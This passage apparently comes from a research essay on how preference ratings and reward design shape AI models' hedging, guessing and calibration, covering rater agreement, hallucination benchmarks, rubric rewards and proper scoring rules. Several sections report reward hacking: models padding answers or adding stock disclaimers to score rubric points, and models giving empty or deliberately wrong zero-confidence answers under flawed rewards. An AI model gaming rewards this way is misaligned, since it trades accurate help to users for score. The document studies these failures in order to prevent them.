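| "The roadworks are the likeliest cause, but it could have been the price rise instead. If sales stayed low after the street reopened, suspect the prices." | 2 | Ranking | Yes | Yes |

Hedging an answer doesn't change its entries, so researchers can study tone separately. The last answer names fewer causes than the two before it but gives the shopkeeper a way to find out which explanation is right. Combining the entries into one score would hide that difference, and a model trained on that score could raise its score by listing causes indiscriminately.

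The sheet alone also can't show that an answer names too few causes, so someone who knows the case should list the causes the evidence supports before coding starts. The shop's original records support three. If takings had instead fallen and recovered exactly as the street closed and reopened, the list would contain only the roadworks. Coders can also use the list to mark causes that a model has invented.

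### Agreement between coders

Two people should code the same sample independently, without knowing which model or checkpoint wrote each answer. Simple percentage agreement is misleading when one entry is rare. Suppose two coders agree on 90 of 100 answers about whether there is a rival explanation, and each says "no" 90 times. Coders who said "no" that often at random would agree on 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

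kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If coders agree on 90% of answers and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance also matters when an AI model does the coding. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues report in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* that their AI judge agreed with the majority of expert raters in 83.3% of reviewed cases, for a kappa of 0.667. When coders count the causes in an answer, a weighted kappa would treat "two" against "three" as a smaller disagreement than "one" against "five".

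Coders can also agree on the wrong rule. In *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), two raters judged AI models' answers, and their kappa for correctness was 0.85. But both had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, though the study's rules counted them as abstentions. The researchers later changed 247 labels. Kappa for hedging was 0.50 at first. The raters then reread the definitions, scored the same answers again and agreed on every one. Perfect agreement on answers they had already scored is weak evidence that the definitions are clear, and a fresh sample would have been a better test. Coders using the sheet should practise on answers with agreed entries, then measure kappa on answers they haven't seen.

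### Hedging in current models

A November 2026 study by Sadi and colleagues measures how often models hedge without being asked to. They put 142 factual questions to five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. Each question also had a version missing a key detail. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions and answered the rest.

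Of all the wrong answers, 75.3% were classed as unhedged, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Only 2.1% of wrong answers used emphatic words like "definitely". The other unhedged answers fell into a middle category that covered plain statements but also words such as "likely" and "generally", which most other studies count as hedges. The share of wrong answers that expressed no doubt must therefore be somewhat lower than 75.3%.

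The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The AUROC was 0.56, barely above the 0.5 that guessing would give. AUROC here is the chance that a random wrong answer is worded more doubtfully than a random right one, with ties counting as half.

Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40%, so hedging was somewhat informative. AUROC was low mainly because most wrong answers had no hedge to distinguish them from correct ones. The models hedged wrong answers only slightly more often when the question was missing information (27.3%) than when it was complete (22.3%), and chance could explain the difference.

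None of this identifies preference ratings as the cause. The study covers only finished models, not earlier checkpoints, and Sadi and colleagues make no claims about mechanisms. Imitation of confident examples or tests that reward guessing could produce the same pattern. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may also have contributed, because hedges are easy to cut to keep an answer short.

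### Guessing in current models

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, measures whether models guess when they don't know a fact. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, and an AI model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

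Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the October figures below, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives those for November:

| Model | Month | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 4 Argon** | October | 4% |
| **Gemini 4 Carbon** | October | 11% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | October | 50% |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | October | 50% |
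| **GPT-6.2 Sol** | November | 55% |
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | November | 59% |

The 4% figure no longer describes the Gemini app, because Gemini 4 Neon had replaced Argon there by November 19, according to *'3x the speed and 60% of the cost'* (Constantin, 2026).

The formula leaves out the questions a model got right, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of its answers are false. Claude Opus 5.5 also had a net score of 48, which is the percentage of questions it got right minus the percentage it got wrong. Together, these figures imply that it got about 65% of questions right and 17% wrong. The rate also depends on how much a model knows. If two models each give 10 wrong answers to 100 questions, but one gets 80 right and the other gets 40 right, their rates are 50% and 17%.

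The rate measures guessing, not tone or calibration. The four grades don't record hedges, so a wrong answer that begins "I think" presumably counts the same as one that doesn't. The formula also doesn't use the model's confidence. A model that rarely guesses could therefore sound more certain in its guesses than one that guesses often.

The range from 4% to 59% doesn't isolate the effect of preference ratings, because the models come from different companies and differ in every stage of training. Google used human preference data for Gemini 3 Pro, and if it did so again for Gemini 4, then models trained on such data can still guess very little. Rates can also change quickly within one company. On an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but comparing two finished models can't show which change in training caused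 the drop.

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the AA-Omniscience benchmark, it blamed models' guessing, as Kalai and colleagues do, on tests that don't penalize wrong answers. The company's main index now gives some weight to a low hallucination rate, so developers have a reason to reduce guessing whatever their raters prefer. The benchmark would be more informative about preference ratings if a developer ran it on checkpoints from before and after preference training and published both results.

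## Rating procedures that can credit justified doubt

If tests show that human ratings made a model overconfident, the developer can change how people rate answers. There is some evidence for most of the changes below, but very little of it comes from people rating hedged answers against unhedged ones.

### Telling raters when a hedge is right

Without guidance, each rater has to decide alone whether "probably" is honest or evasive. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, offer a five-point scale for judging how AI models express uncertainty about patients. Here it is in shortened form, with examples adapted to the shop whose sales fell:

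| Score | What the answer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Expresses false certainty | "The roadworks caused the fall." |
| **2** | Hedges without saying what is uncertain | "Many things affect sales, so please consult an accountant." |
| **3** | Names the source of the doubt | "Without daily takings, I can't separate the roadworks from the price rise." |
| **4** | Matches its confidence to the evidence | "The roadworks, the price rise and the rival may all have contributed, and the records don't show which mattered most." |
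| **5** | Also separates the probable from the possible and suggests a next step | "The roadworks probably cut sales, and the price rise or the rival may have too. Compare takings before and after the street reopened." |

A scale like this discourages raters from marking down all expressions of doubt, because a vague hedge scores 2 and a well-judged one scores 4 or 5. Jiang and colleagues haven't yet tested whether different raters would give the same scores.

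Physicians seem able to agree about hedging. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to medical questions met written criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases overall, 30.0% of cases about seeking missing context, and 19.2% of cases about hedging. However, checking an answer against a criterion is easier than choosing between two answers, and people can agree on a wrong judgement.

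Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the question more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Raters should see the same records as the model, with a note on whether more information could settle the question. The gain would probably be modest, because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Someone who knows the case would also have to write the note.

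### Checking facts before judging style

Hosking's raters found it hard to separate accuracy from general quality, so putting three questions on one form may not produce three independent ratings. A better procedure would split the work among three people. The first checks each claim against the records and marks how strongly the evidence supports it. The second sees those marks and rates whether the answer's confidence fits them. The third rates how useful the answer would be to the shopkeeper.

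The rating for confidence isn't a measure of calibration, but the developer can calculate that later from the checker's marks on many answers.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people were much better at telling good advice from bad when they learned the correct answers. Participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI adviser that was either always right or always wrong. Those who saw the correct answer after each conversation followed the accurate adviser 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Those who didn't see it followed the accurate adviser 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%. The study supports giving raters the facts, but it doesn't test the three-person procedure, because participants saw the correct answer only after deciding.

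The extra work is expensive, especially for long answers with dozens of claims. It also gives the developer several numbers to combine, and adding them would let great usefulness make up for false certainty.

### Expert raters

Expert raters can spot errors that other raters would miss, and they know which doubts are reasonable. But they are scarcer and cost more. They may also be overconfident, as Tetlock's forecasters were, and an overconfident expert could mistake a justified "probably" for ignorance and mark it down.

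A developer could check for this by asking experts to assign probabilities to claims in their field that are already known to be true or false. If an expert is right on only 70% of the claims they call 95% certain, the developer has reason to give less weight to that expert's views on how sure an answer should sound. The expert could still be good at finding factual errors.

### Rating answers singly or in pairs

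Radzevick and Moore's advisers became more overconfident when they competed for customers, which is a reason to try rating each answer alone. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) compared this format with rating answers in pairs, using four language models as judges. They took pairs of answers that a judge had already ranked and rewrote the loser in a more assertive tone. The rewritten answer overtook the winner in 35.5% of cases when the judge compared the two directly, but in only 9.0% when it scored each answer separately.

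In another test, the two answers followed their instructions equally well. Separate scores were tied in 85 to 93% of cases, depending on the judge, while direct comparisons were tied in only 2 to 7%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes a similar problem with GPT-4o-mini. Its scores for two answers differed by an average of 0.19 points out of 10, yet it picked winners in direct comparisons and often changed its choice when asked again. A forced choice can apparently create a preference between answers that hardly differ in quality, and tone could then decide the winner.

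Human raters may behave differently. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students rate 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data, with two students rating each pair. Each student scored the answers from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the same answers in pairs.

The students agreed with each other about equally in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for single scores and 0.43 for pairs. But a student's own judgements in the two formats correlated at only 0.55, and most answers that caused strong disagreement in one format did not cause it in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats may measure different things.

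The study didn't test hedges, and the researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined, so it can't show which format is fairer to answers that express doubt. A developer could find out by having people rate minimal pairs in both formats. Single scores also have drawbacks, because raters use the scale differently and may miss small differences that a direct comparison would reveal. If the developer uses direct comparisons, allowing ties at least lets raters record that they have no preference.

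### Written reasons

Two answers usually differ in many ways, and the choice alone doesn't show which difference mattered. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested a system that showed people, after each choice, short statements of what it had inferred about their preferences. People could confirm, remove or change these statements. In experiments on moral dilemmas (450 people) and films (449 people), including these corrections improved predictions of the participants' other choices.

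In a rating task, the statement might be "You preferred this answer because it sounded more certain." A rater who had chosen the answer for its better evidence could remove the statement, so the reward model wouldn't learn to reward certainty from that choice. This takes extra time on every comparison, and it works only if raters know why they chose an answer. Price and Stone's students thought the confident adviser had made more correct calls, so they might sincerely have given accuracy as their reason. Written reasons are better at correcting a reward model's mistakes than at exposing biases raters don't know they have.

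### Rating after the outcome

Evaluators usually rate advice before anyone has acted on it, when a false promise can still look attractive. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing the evaluator a simulated outcome first. A user talks to a shopping assistant and decides what to buy, a language model simulates the result, and the evaluator then rates the conversation. The simulation uses the product's real features, so the assistant can't improve the result by exaggerating.

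For training, a language model played both the customer and the evaluator. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two assistants, trained on either immediate or hindsight feedback:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5)** | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| **Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5)** | 2.65 | 3.71 |
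| **Value of the decision (−1 to 1)** | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| **Share who regretted the decision** | 64% | 23% |

The value was −1 for buying something that lacked a required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase at the lowest price. People liked the two assistants about equally until they learned what they had bought. In one example, the assistant trained on immediate feedback said two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the other said none of the options had it.

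This is good evidence that rating answers in hindsight can penalize false claims about simple facts, but hindsight may work badly for uncertain claims. Suppose the evidence in many cases like the shop's gives roadworks a 70% chance of being the cause. One answer says "The roadworks caused the fall" and another says "The roadworks probably caused the fall." If raters learn the truth and pick the answer that now looks better, they will choose the unhedged answer in the 70% of cases where the roadworks were to blame. A reward model trained on those choices would score the unhedged answer about 0.85 higher, although the hedged answer was better justified every time.

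Raters could use the outcome to check facts but judge confidence by the evidence available when the model answered. Jiang and colleagues apply the same principle to diagnosis, so a sensible list of possible diseases doesn't lose marks just because the eventual diagnosis wasn't listed first. The developer could also compute a reward from the model's stated confidence and the outcome, without asking raters to weigh the two.

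Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and often nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) used a faster method, in which expert raters scored advice on six statements and then ranked answers while imagining that the person had followed the advice for several months. This may make raters think about consequences, but it still relies on their predictions, so a rater who believes a false claim about a television will imagine that the customer is satisfied with it.

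### Ratings without settled preferences

All these procedures assume that raters have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that they often don't. In the PRISM dataset, one person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers suggest that this answer could look balanced or evasive depending on what the rater had in mind. The same difficulty is common in judging hedges.

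They then examined PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful in 18.6% of cases. Inconsistency therefore didn't average out, and deciding whose ratings to keep could substantially change what a reward model learns.

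The result concerns the harmfulness of prompts, so it doesn't show that inconsistent raters favour confident answers, or that removing them would make ratings fairer to answers that express doubt. A similar filter could move ratings of confidence in either direction or not at all. The result also doesn't show that the consistent raters were right. Someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 will look both strict and consistent, and someone who always picks the more confident answer would pass any consistency check. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that such checks can't detect raters who consistently apply their own reading of a criterion, and they leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

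Checking whether raters are consistent is still worthwhile because it can take little work. A developer could show raters a few pairs of hedged and plain answers, then show them the same pairs a week later with the order reversed. If many raters changed their minds, their choices on those pairs would be weak evidence of any preference about doubt, and the developer could clarify the instructions before collecting more ratings.

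### Giving raters the right choices

Even perfect raters can't express a preference between kinds of answer they never see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, reports that a model's default answers to a prompt are too alike for developers to learn the range of people's preferences from them. Generating more varied answers made those preferences easier to learn. To find out whether raters prefer answers that give one cause or several, a developer would need to show them a good answer of each kind side by side.

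The shop can supply such a set. Suppose the price rise and the new rival both date from the start of the month. Takings were 30% below normal during the two weeks when the street was closed. In one version of the records they stayed 10% down for the other two weeks, and in another they were normal. Raters see one version and compare these answers:

- **One cause:** "The roadworks probably caused the fall. They closed the street for two weeks, which kept customers away from the shop."
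- **Several causes:** "The roadworks probably caused half of the fall, and the price rise and the new rival together caused the rest."

Both answers are 20 words long and contain one "probably". If takings stayed 10% down, the answer with several causes is better. The month's average fall was 20%, and a steady 10% loss from the prices and the rival would leave the roadworks responsible for the other half. If takings returned to normal, the roadworks explain everything and the single cause is better. The full set also varies tone and includes an answer with a cause that the records don't support:

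| Takings in the other two weeks | Answers compared | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| **10% down** | One cause and several, both with "probably" | Several causes |
| **Normal** | The same two answers | One cause |
| **10% down** | One cause and several, both without "probably" | Several causes |
| **10% down** | One cause without "probably", several with it | Several causes |
| **10% down** | Several causes, and the same answer with bad weather added | The answer without bad weather |

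Suppose raters wrongly choose the single cause 35% of the time when takings stayed down, but wrongly choose several causes only 10% of the time when takings recovered. These raters would be using the evidence but favoring a single cause. If removing "probably" only from the single-cause answer raises the 35% to 50%, a confident tone strengthens that preference. The developer would need similar sets for many other questions, since raters may have particular views about shops. Raters should also see the arithmetic, because most of the preference for one disease disappeared when Lombrozo did the calculation for her students.

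### Ritual hedging

Training a model against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, can teach it to hedge by habit. Some developers now have a second language model score each answer against a rubric and use the total as the reward. If one criterion is "mentions uncertainty", the model being trained can earn those points by ending every answer with "but other factors may be involved".

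Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that 90.2% of the points in their medical and science rubrics rewarded answers for including something. Only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. They describe overconfidence as one of the faults that are hard to list in advance. After training on the medical rubrics, three strong judges using the rubric preferred the new model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the judges preferred the original model on 78.4% and rated the new answers as more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise.

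According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), items that rewarded safety advice, such as telling the user to see a healthcare provider, carried 8.4% of the weight, and a model could satisfy them with stock disclaimers. Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence is correlational, so it doesn't prove that the balance of criteria caused the decline.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests how the points are combined. When a small model trained on the sum of its points for medical criteria, its rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether it stated an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model could make up for missing the key decision by adding easier material. The researchers then grouped related criteria, gave credit only when an answer met the whole group, and withheld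 credit for specified failures such as delaying urgent care. The score on the physicians' criteria rose to 36.8, still well below the original 54.1.

Rubrics can reward real doubt if their criteria are specific to the question. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) gives an example about saffron tea for mild depression. The rubric deducted 10 points for stating that the tea works as well as other antidepressants and added 7 for discussing the trial evidence while preserving uncertainty about the effects. The original model made that claim and missed the 7 points, while the trained model avoided the claim and earned them. This is a single case that the researchers chose as an illustration.

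For the shop, a specific criterion would be "explains that takings stayed down after the street reopened, so the roadworks can't account for the whole fall". A stock disclaimer wouldn't satisfy it. For the version in which takings recovered, the criteria need to penalize answers that still blame the prices or the rival, so that the model also learns when doubt is unjustified. The main drawback of this approach is that someone has to write such criteria for every question.

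### Recommending an action under uncertainty

A shopkeeper may reasonably want to know what to do, and raters who reject three possible causes and no advice aren't necessarily biased against doubt. But an answer can be firm about an action while remaining unsure about the explanation. If takings stayed 10% down, a good answer might be:

"I suggest going back to the old prices for two weeks. The roadworks probably caused half of last month's fall, but takings stayed down after the street reopened, and either the price rise or the new rival could explain that. I'd keep the old prices if takings recover, but if they don't, the rival is the more likely cause."

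Suppose the trial costs £300 in lost profit and would gain the shop £2,000 over the next year if the price rise is the cause, which has probability p. The expected gain is £2,000 × p − £300, which is positive whenever p is above 15%. The model can therefore recommend the trial with confidence even if it cannot tell whether p is 30% or 70%, because both are above 15%.

The recommendation comes first so the shopkeeper doesn't have to search for it among the caveats. The order matters much more in an emergency. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes an answer that didn't advise calling 911 until more than 2,000 characters in. Raters could score the action and the explanation separately, so that an answer gets credit for a clear recommendation without expressing more certainty about the cause.

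## Reward rules that favour calibrated answers

Better rating procedures still rely on people to recognise when doubt is justified. When a question has a known answer, a developer can instead calculate the reward from the model's stated confidence and whether its answer was correct. With a suitable formula, the model gets the highest average reward by stating the true chance that its answer is correct.

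### Why overclaiming stops paying

Suppose a model answers a question and states its confidence, c, as a number from 0 to 1. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the reward is just y, the model loses nothing by claiming 100% every time. A better reward subtracts the squared error that the Brier score uses:

reward = y − (c − y)²

For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the rewards are:

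| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| **60%** | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| **100%** | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

Claiming 100% instead of 60% gains 0.16 when the answer is right but loses 0.64 when it is wrong. More generally, if the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) × c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

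The term (c − p)² is zero when the stated confidence c equals p and positive otherwise, so a model always earns the most on average by reporting p. This makes the squared penalty a proper scoring rule. A model that reports p earns p² on average, which rises with p, so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Squaring the error is essential. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between c and y, the average reward would be (2p − 1)c. At p = 0.6, this reward keeps rising until c reaches 100%. PPO-C has the same problem because its reward also changes linearly with confidence.

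### Training with a calibration reward

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained language models with the squared-penalty formula, a method they called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, answers it, considers how the answer might be wrong, and states its confidence in the answer.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. In a separate run they used 15,000 maths problems. The table compares RLCR with a reward for correctness alone:

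| Test | Accuracy: correctness only | Accuracy: RLCR | Calibration error: correctness only | Calibration error: RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| **Six other tests, after HotpotQA training** | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| **Maths** | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| **Five other tests, after maths training** | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

RLCR made the model much better calibrated on familiar kinds of questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. It also improved calibration on unfamiliar tests, although calibration errors of 0.21 and 0.25 are still large. When the model gave different answers to the same question on repeated attempts, its confidence in those answers sometimes added up to more than 100%.

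Most of the improvement came from the reward. Telling the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model's error was 0.09 even when it skipped the analysis. The gain varied between models. For Qwen3-8B, calibration error was 0.36 with the correctness reward and 0.23 with RLCR.

### Keeping correctness in the reward

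Without y, the formula would still favour honest confidence, but not good answers. A model that honestly states 60% would average −0.24, while one that writes nonsense and states 0% would score 0, the maximum. When Damani and colleagues trained on the penalty alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy.

Too large a penalty can have a similar effect. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the squared penalty must not carry more weight than correctness. If a developer doubles the penalty, an honest answer earns an average of p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. On hard questions, the model could then earn more by answering wrongly on purpose and stating 0% confidence.

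The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, is riskier because its penalty has no upper limit. It adds ln(c) to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the model's stated confidence. If a right answer also earns one point, the model gets a higher expected reward from a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

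Damani and colleagues tested this with a game in which the model saw up to five random draws and predicted the next from five options. The model trained with the logarithmic score almost always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence, while the one trained with the squared penalty made real predictions and was right 34% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version did not do this and answered 59.5% of questions correctly. Tan and colleagues later found that rewards with the same flaw as the logarithmic score can also lead models to answer some questions deliberately wrongly in practical datasets.

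A developer can also penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence while still giving a model the highest average reward for stating its actual confidence. If c is the model's stated probability of being right, one of Tan and colleagues' rewards gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 80% lowers the average reward by 0.077, while stating 40% lowers it by 0.038. In their experiments, such rewards tended to make models less confident than the alternatives did, so they might help offset a bias toward confidence from other parts of training.

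### Calibrated but uninformative answers

A model that states its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer has no calibration error, but it earns a higher squared-penalty reward if it states more confidence in the answers that are more likely to be right. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 90% chance of being right and half have a 30% chance. The reward averages 0.36 if the model states 60% confidence every time and 0.45 if it states 90% for the first half and 30% for the second.

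Training may still fail to produce those differences. In another experiment, Damani and colleagues started with the correctness-only model and applied the calibration penalty to its analysis and stated confidence, but not to its answers. Accuracy stayed at 62% and calibration error fell to 0.08. But right answers received higher confidence than wrong ones only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. With full RLCR, the figure was 69%.

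### Making "I don't know" worth saying

Instead of asking for a number, a developer can make it worthwhile for the model to decline questions it would probably get wrong. The method follows from Kalai and colleagues' argument that ordinary tests reward guessing. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, call their version Reinforced Hesitation. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ, which the developer chooses. Answering is worthwhile when

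p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ/(1 + λ)

If λ is 1, the model should answer when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. If λ is 10, it needs more than 91%.

Just telling a model about the penalty had little effect. The researchers gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions with stated penalties of up to 100 points per error. None of the models declined to answer any of the 1,273 medical questions. On graduate-level science questions, however, GPT-4o declined 21% at the highest penalty, compared with 5% when no penalty was stated. Newer models may follow such instructions better.

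Training on the penalty worked better. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, setting λ to 1 reduced wrong answers from about 15% to below 2%. The small model declined about 60% of the harder puzzles and 10% of the easier ones. With λ at 20, it learned to decline everything.

The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-4B on difficult competition maths, using a separate copy for each penalty:

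| λ | Chance of being right needed to answer | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | Any | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| **1** | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| **2** | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% |
| **5** | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% |
| **10** | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 removed nearly half of the wrong answers and less than one percentage point of right ones. Raising it from 5 to 10 removed only 2.5 points of wrong answers and about 19 points of right ones, which makes sense only where errors are very harmful.

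RLCR and Reinforced Hesitation are closely related. A set of hypothetical quizzes, one for each threshold t from 0 to 1, illustrates the connection. Each quiz scores a right answer 1 − t, a wrong answer −t, and an abstention 0. Stating 60% confidence is like answering every quiz with a threshold below 60% and abstaining from the others. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proves that twice the average score over all these quizzes equals the RLCR reward.

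In practice the two methods give different results. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained an RLCR model on the maths problems and counted its answer only when its stated confidence reached λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 10 it got 42.7% right and 2.6% wrong, which is about as few wrong answers as Reinforced Hesitation but far fewer right ones. Many of its right answers were not counted because their stated confidence was below the 91% threshold.

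RLCR's advantage is that one model can serve people with different tolerances for error. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on several values of λ, given in the prompt, it responded only weakly to the value. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* had more success with a 30-billion-parameter model that received the required confidence in its prompt. That model was less overconfident than an RLCR model and scored higher. A 4-billion-parameter version was also less overconfident but scored lower.

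Other recent methods combine the two approaches. *CalibraRL* (2026), designed for answers that draw on retrieved documents, rewards correctness and abstention separately and adds a squared penalty on confidence. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the squared penalty with rewards tied to particular risk tolerances, but reports that removing the penalty made little difference or even helped.

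These rules don't directly discourage a model from giving a single explanation. Under RLCR, a model that names the roadworks as the main cause of the shop's lost sales and honestly states 50% confidence earns the full reward for calibration, even if it never mentions the price rise. Under Reinforced Hesitation, a model can name one cause or decline to answer, but it earns nothing extra for naming other possible causes.

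### Scoring several explanations

To reward a model for including the alternatives, a developer can score the probability it gives to each one. The Brier score extends naturally to a fixed list of possible causes:

loss = Σ (q_k − o_k)²

Here q_k is the probability the model gives to cause k, and o_k is 1 if that was the main cause and 0 otherwise. Suppose the evidence gives the roadworks a 50% chance of being the main cause, the price rise 30% and the new rival 20%. An honest answer has a loss of 0.38 if the roadworks were the main cause, 0.78 if it was the price rise, and 0.98 if it was the rival. Weighting these by their chances gives 0.62. The table compares this with other answers, and a lower loss is better:

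| Roadworks | Price rise | New rival | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 30% | 20% | 0.62 |
| **33%** | 33% | 33% | 0.67 |
| **50%** | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | 0.75 |
| **100%** | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

Naming the roadworks with certainty scores worst of these answers. Giving the roadworks a 50% probability scores better, and also giving the alternatives their probabilities scores better still. But treating all three causes as equally likely scores almost as well as giving each its honest probability, so this rule gives a model only a weak incentive to weight the causes carefully in a case like this.

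*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to several answers. The model lists a set number of candidates and gives a confidence for each. Its reward is one point for each correct candidate, minus the average squared error of its confidences. The confidences must add up to no more than 100% unless several candidates can be right at once.

On DDXPlus, a set of medical cases with several plausible diagnoses each, the new model listed three diagnoses per case, and an average of 0.77 matched the reference list. When an ordinary RLCR model answered three separate times, the average was 0.65. But the first diagnosis on the new model's list was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary RLCR model's answers. Listing alternatives can therefore make the first answer less accurate, which matters to a user who acts on that answer alone. On HotpotQA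 questions with missing paragraphs, however, the new model did slightly better on both measures.

Requiring exactly three candidate causes would also not suit the version of the shop's records in which the roadworks explain the whole fall. But if the model chooses the number and the reward adds up p² for each cause, it can gain by padding the list, since even a cause with a 10% chance of being right would add 0.01 points. Subtracting a fixed amount for each cause would discourage padding without changing the best confidence to state. If that amount were 0.04 points, only causes with more than a 20% chance of being right would be worth adding.

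### Scoring what readers learn

Prose rarely lists probabilities, so Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, scored a reader's forecasts instead. They turned a trivia question into a request for a paragraph on its topic and had a model write the paragraph. A reader then used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to the question. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer.

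To make training affordable, the researchers replaced the human reader with two language models. One extracted possible answers from the paragraph, and the other estimated how likely the paragraph made each answer seem. Before this stage, they trained the writing model on examples of how to express confidence. To create these examples, they sampled several paragraphs on each topic and had another model combine them, adding confidence statements that reflected how often each claim appeared.

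The experiment used Llama 2 7B, a small model even in 2024. When people made forecasts after reading paragraphs from the version trained with this method, their calibration error was 0.116, compared with 0.404 for paragraphs from a version trained to be factually correct. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 60.1% and 59.6%. The method also reduced calibration error from 0.60 to 0.27 in biographies, which were not part of the model's training task.

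This method suits explanations with several causes because it rewards whatever helps the reader forecast well. If a paragraph leads the shopkeeper to give the three causes 50%, 30% and 20%, which match the evidence, the expected reward is −1.03. If a confident paragraph about the roadworks leads the shopkeeper to give them 90%, 5% and 5%, it falls to −1.55. The developer doesn't have to decide which words count as hedges or how many causes to require.

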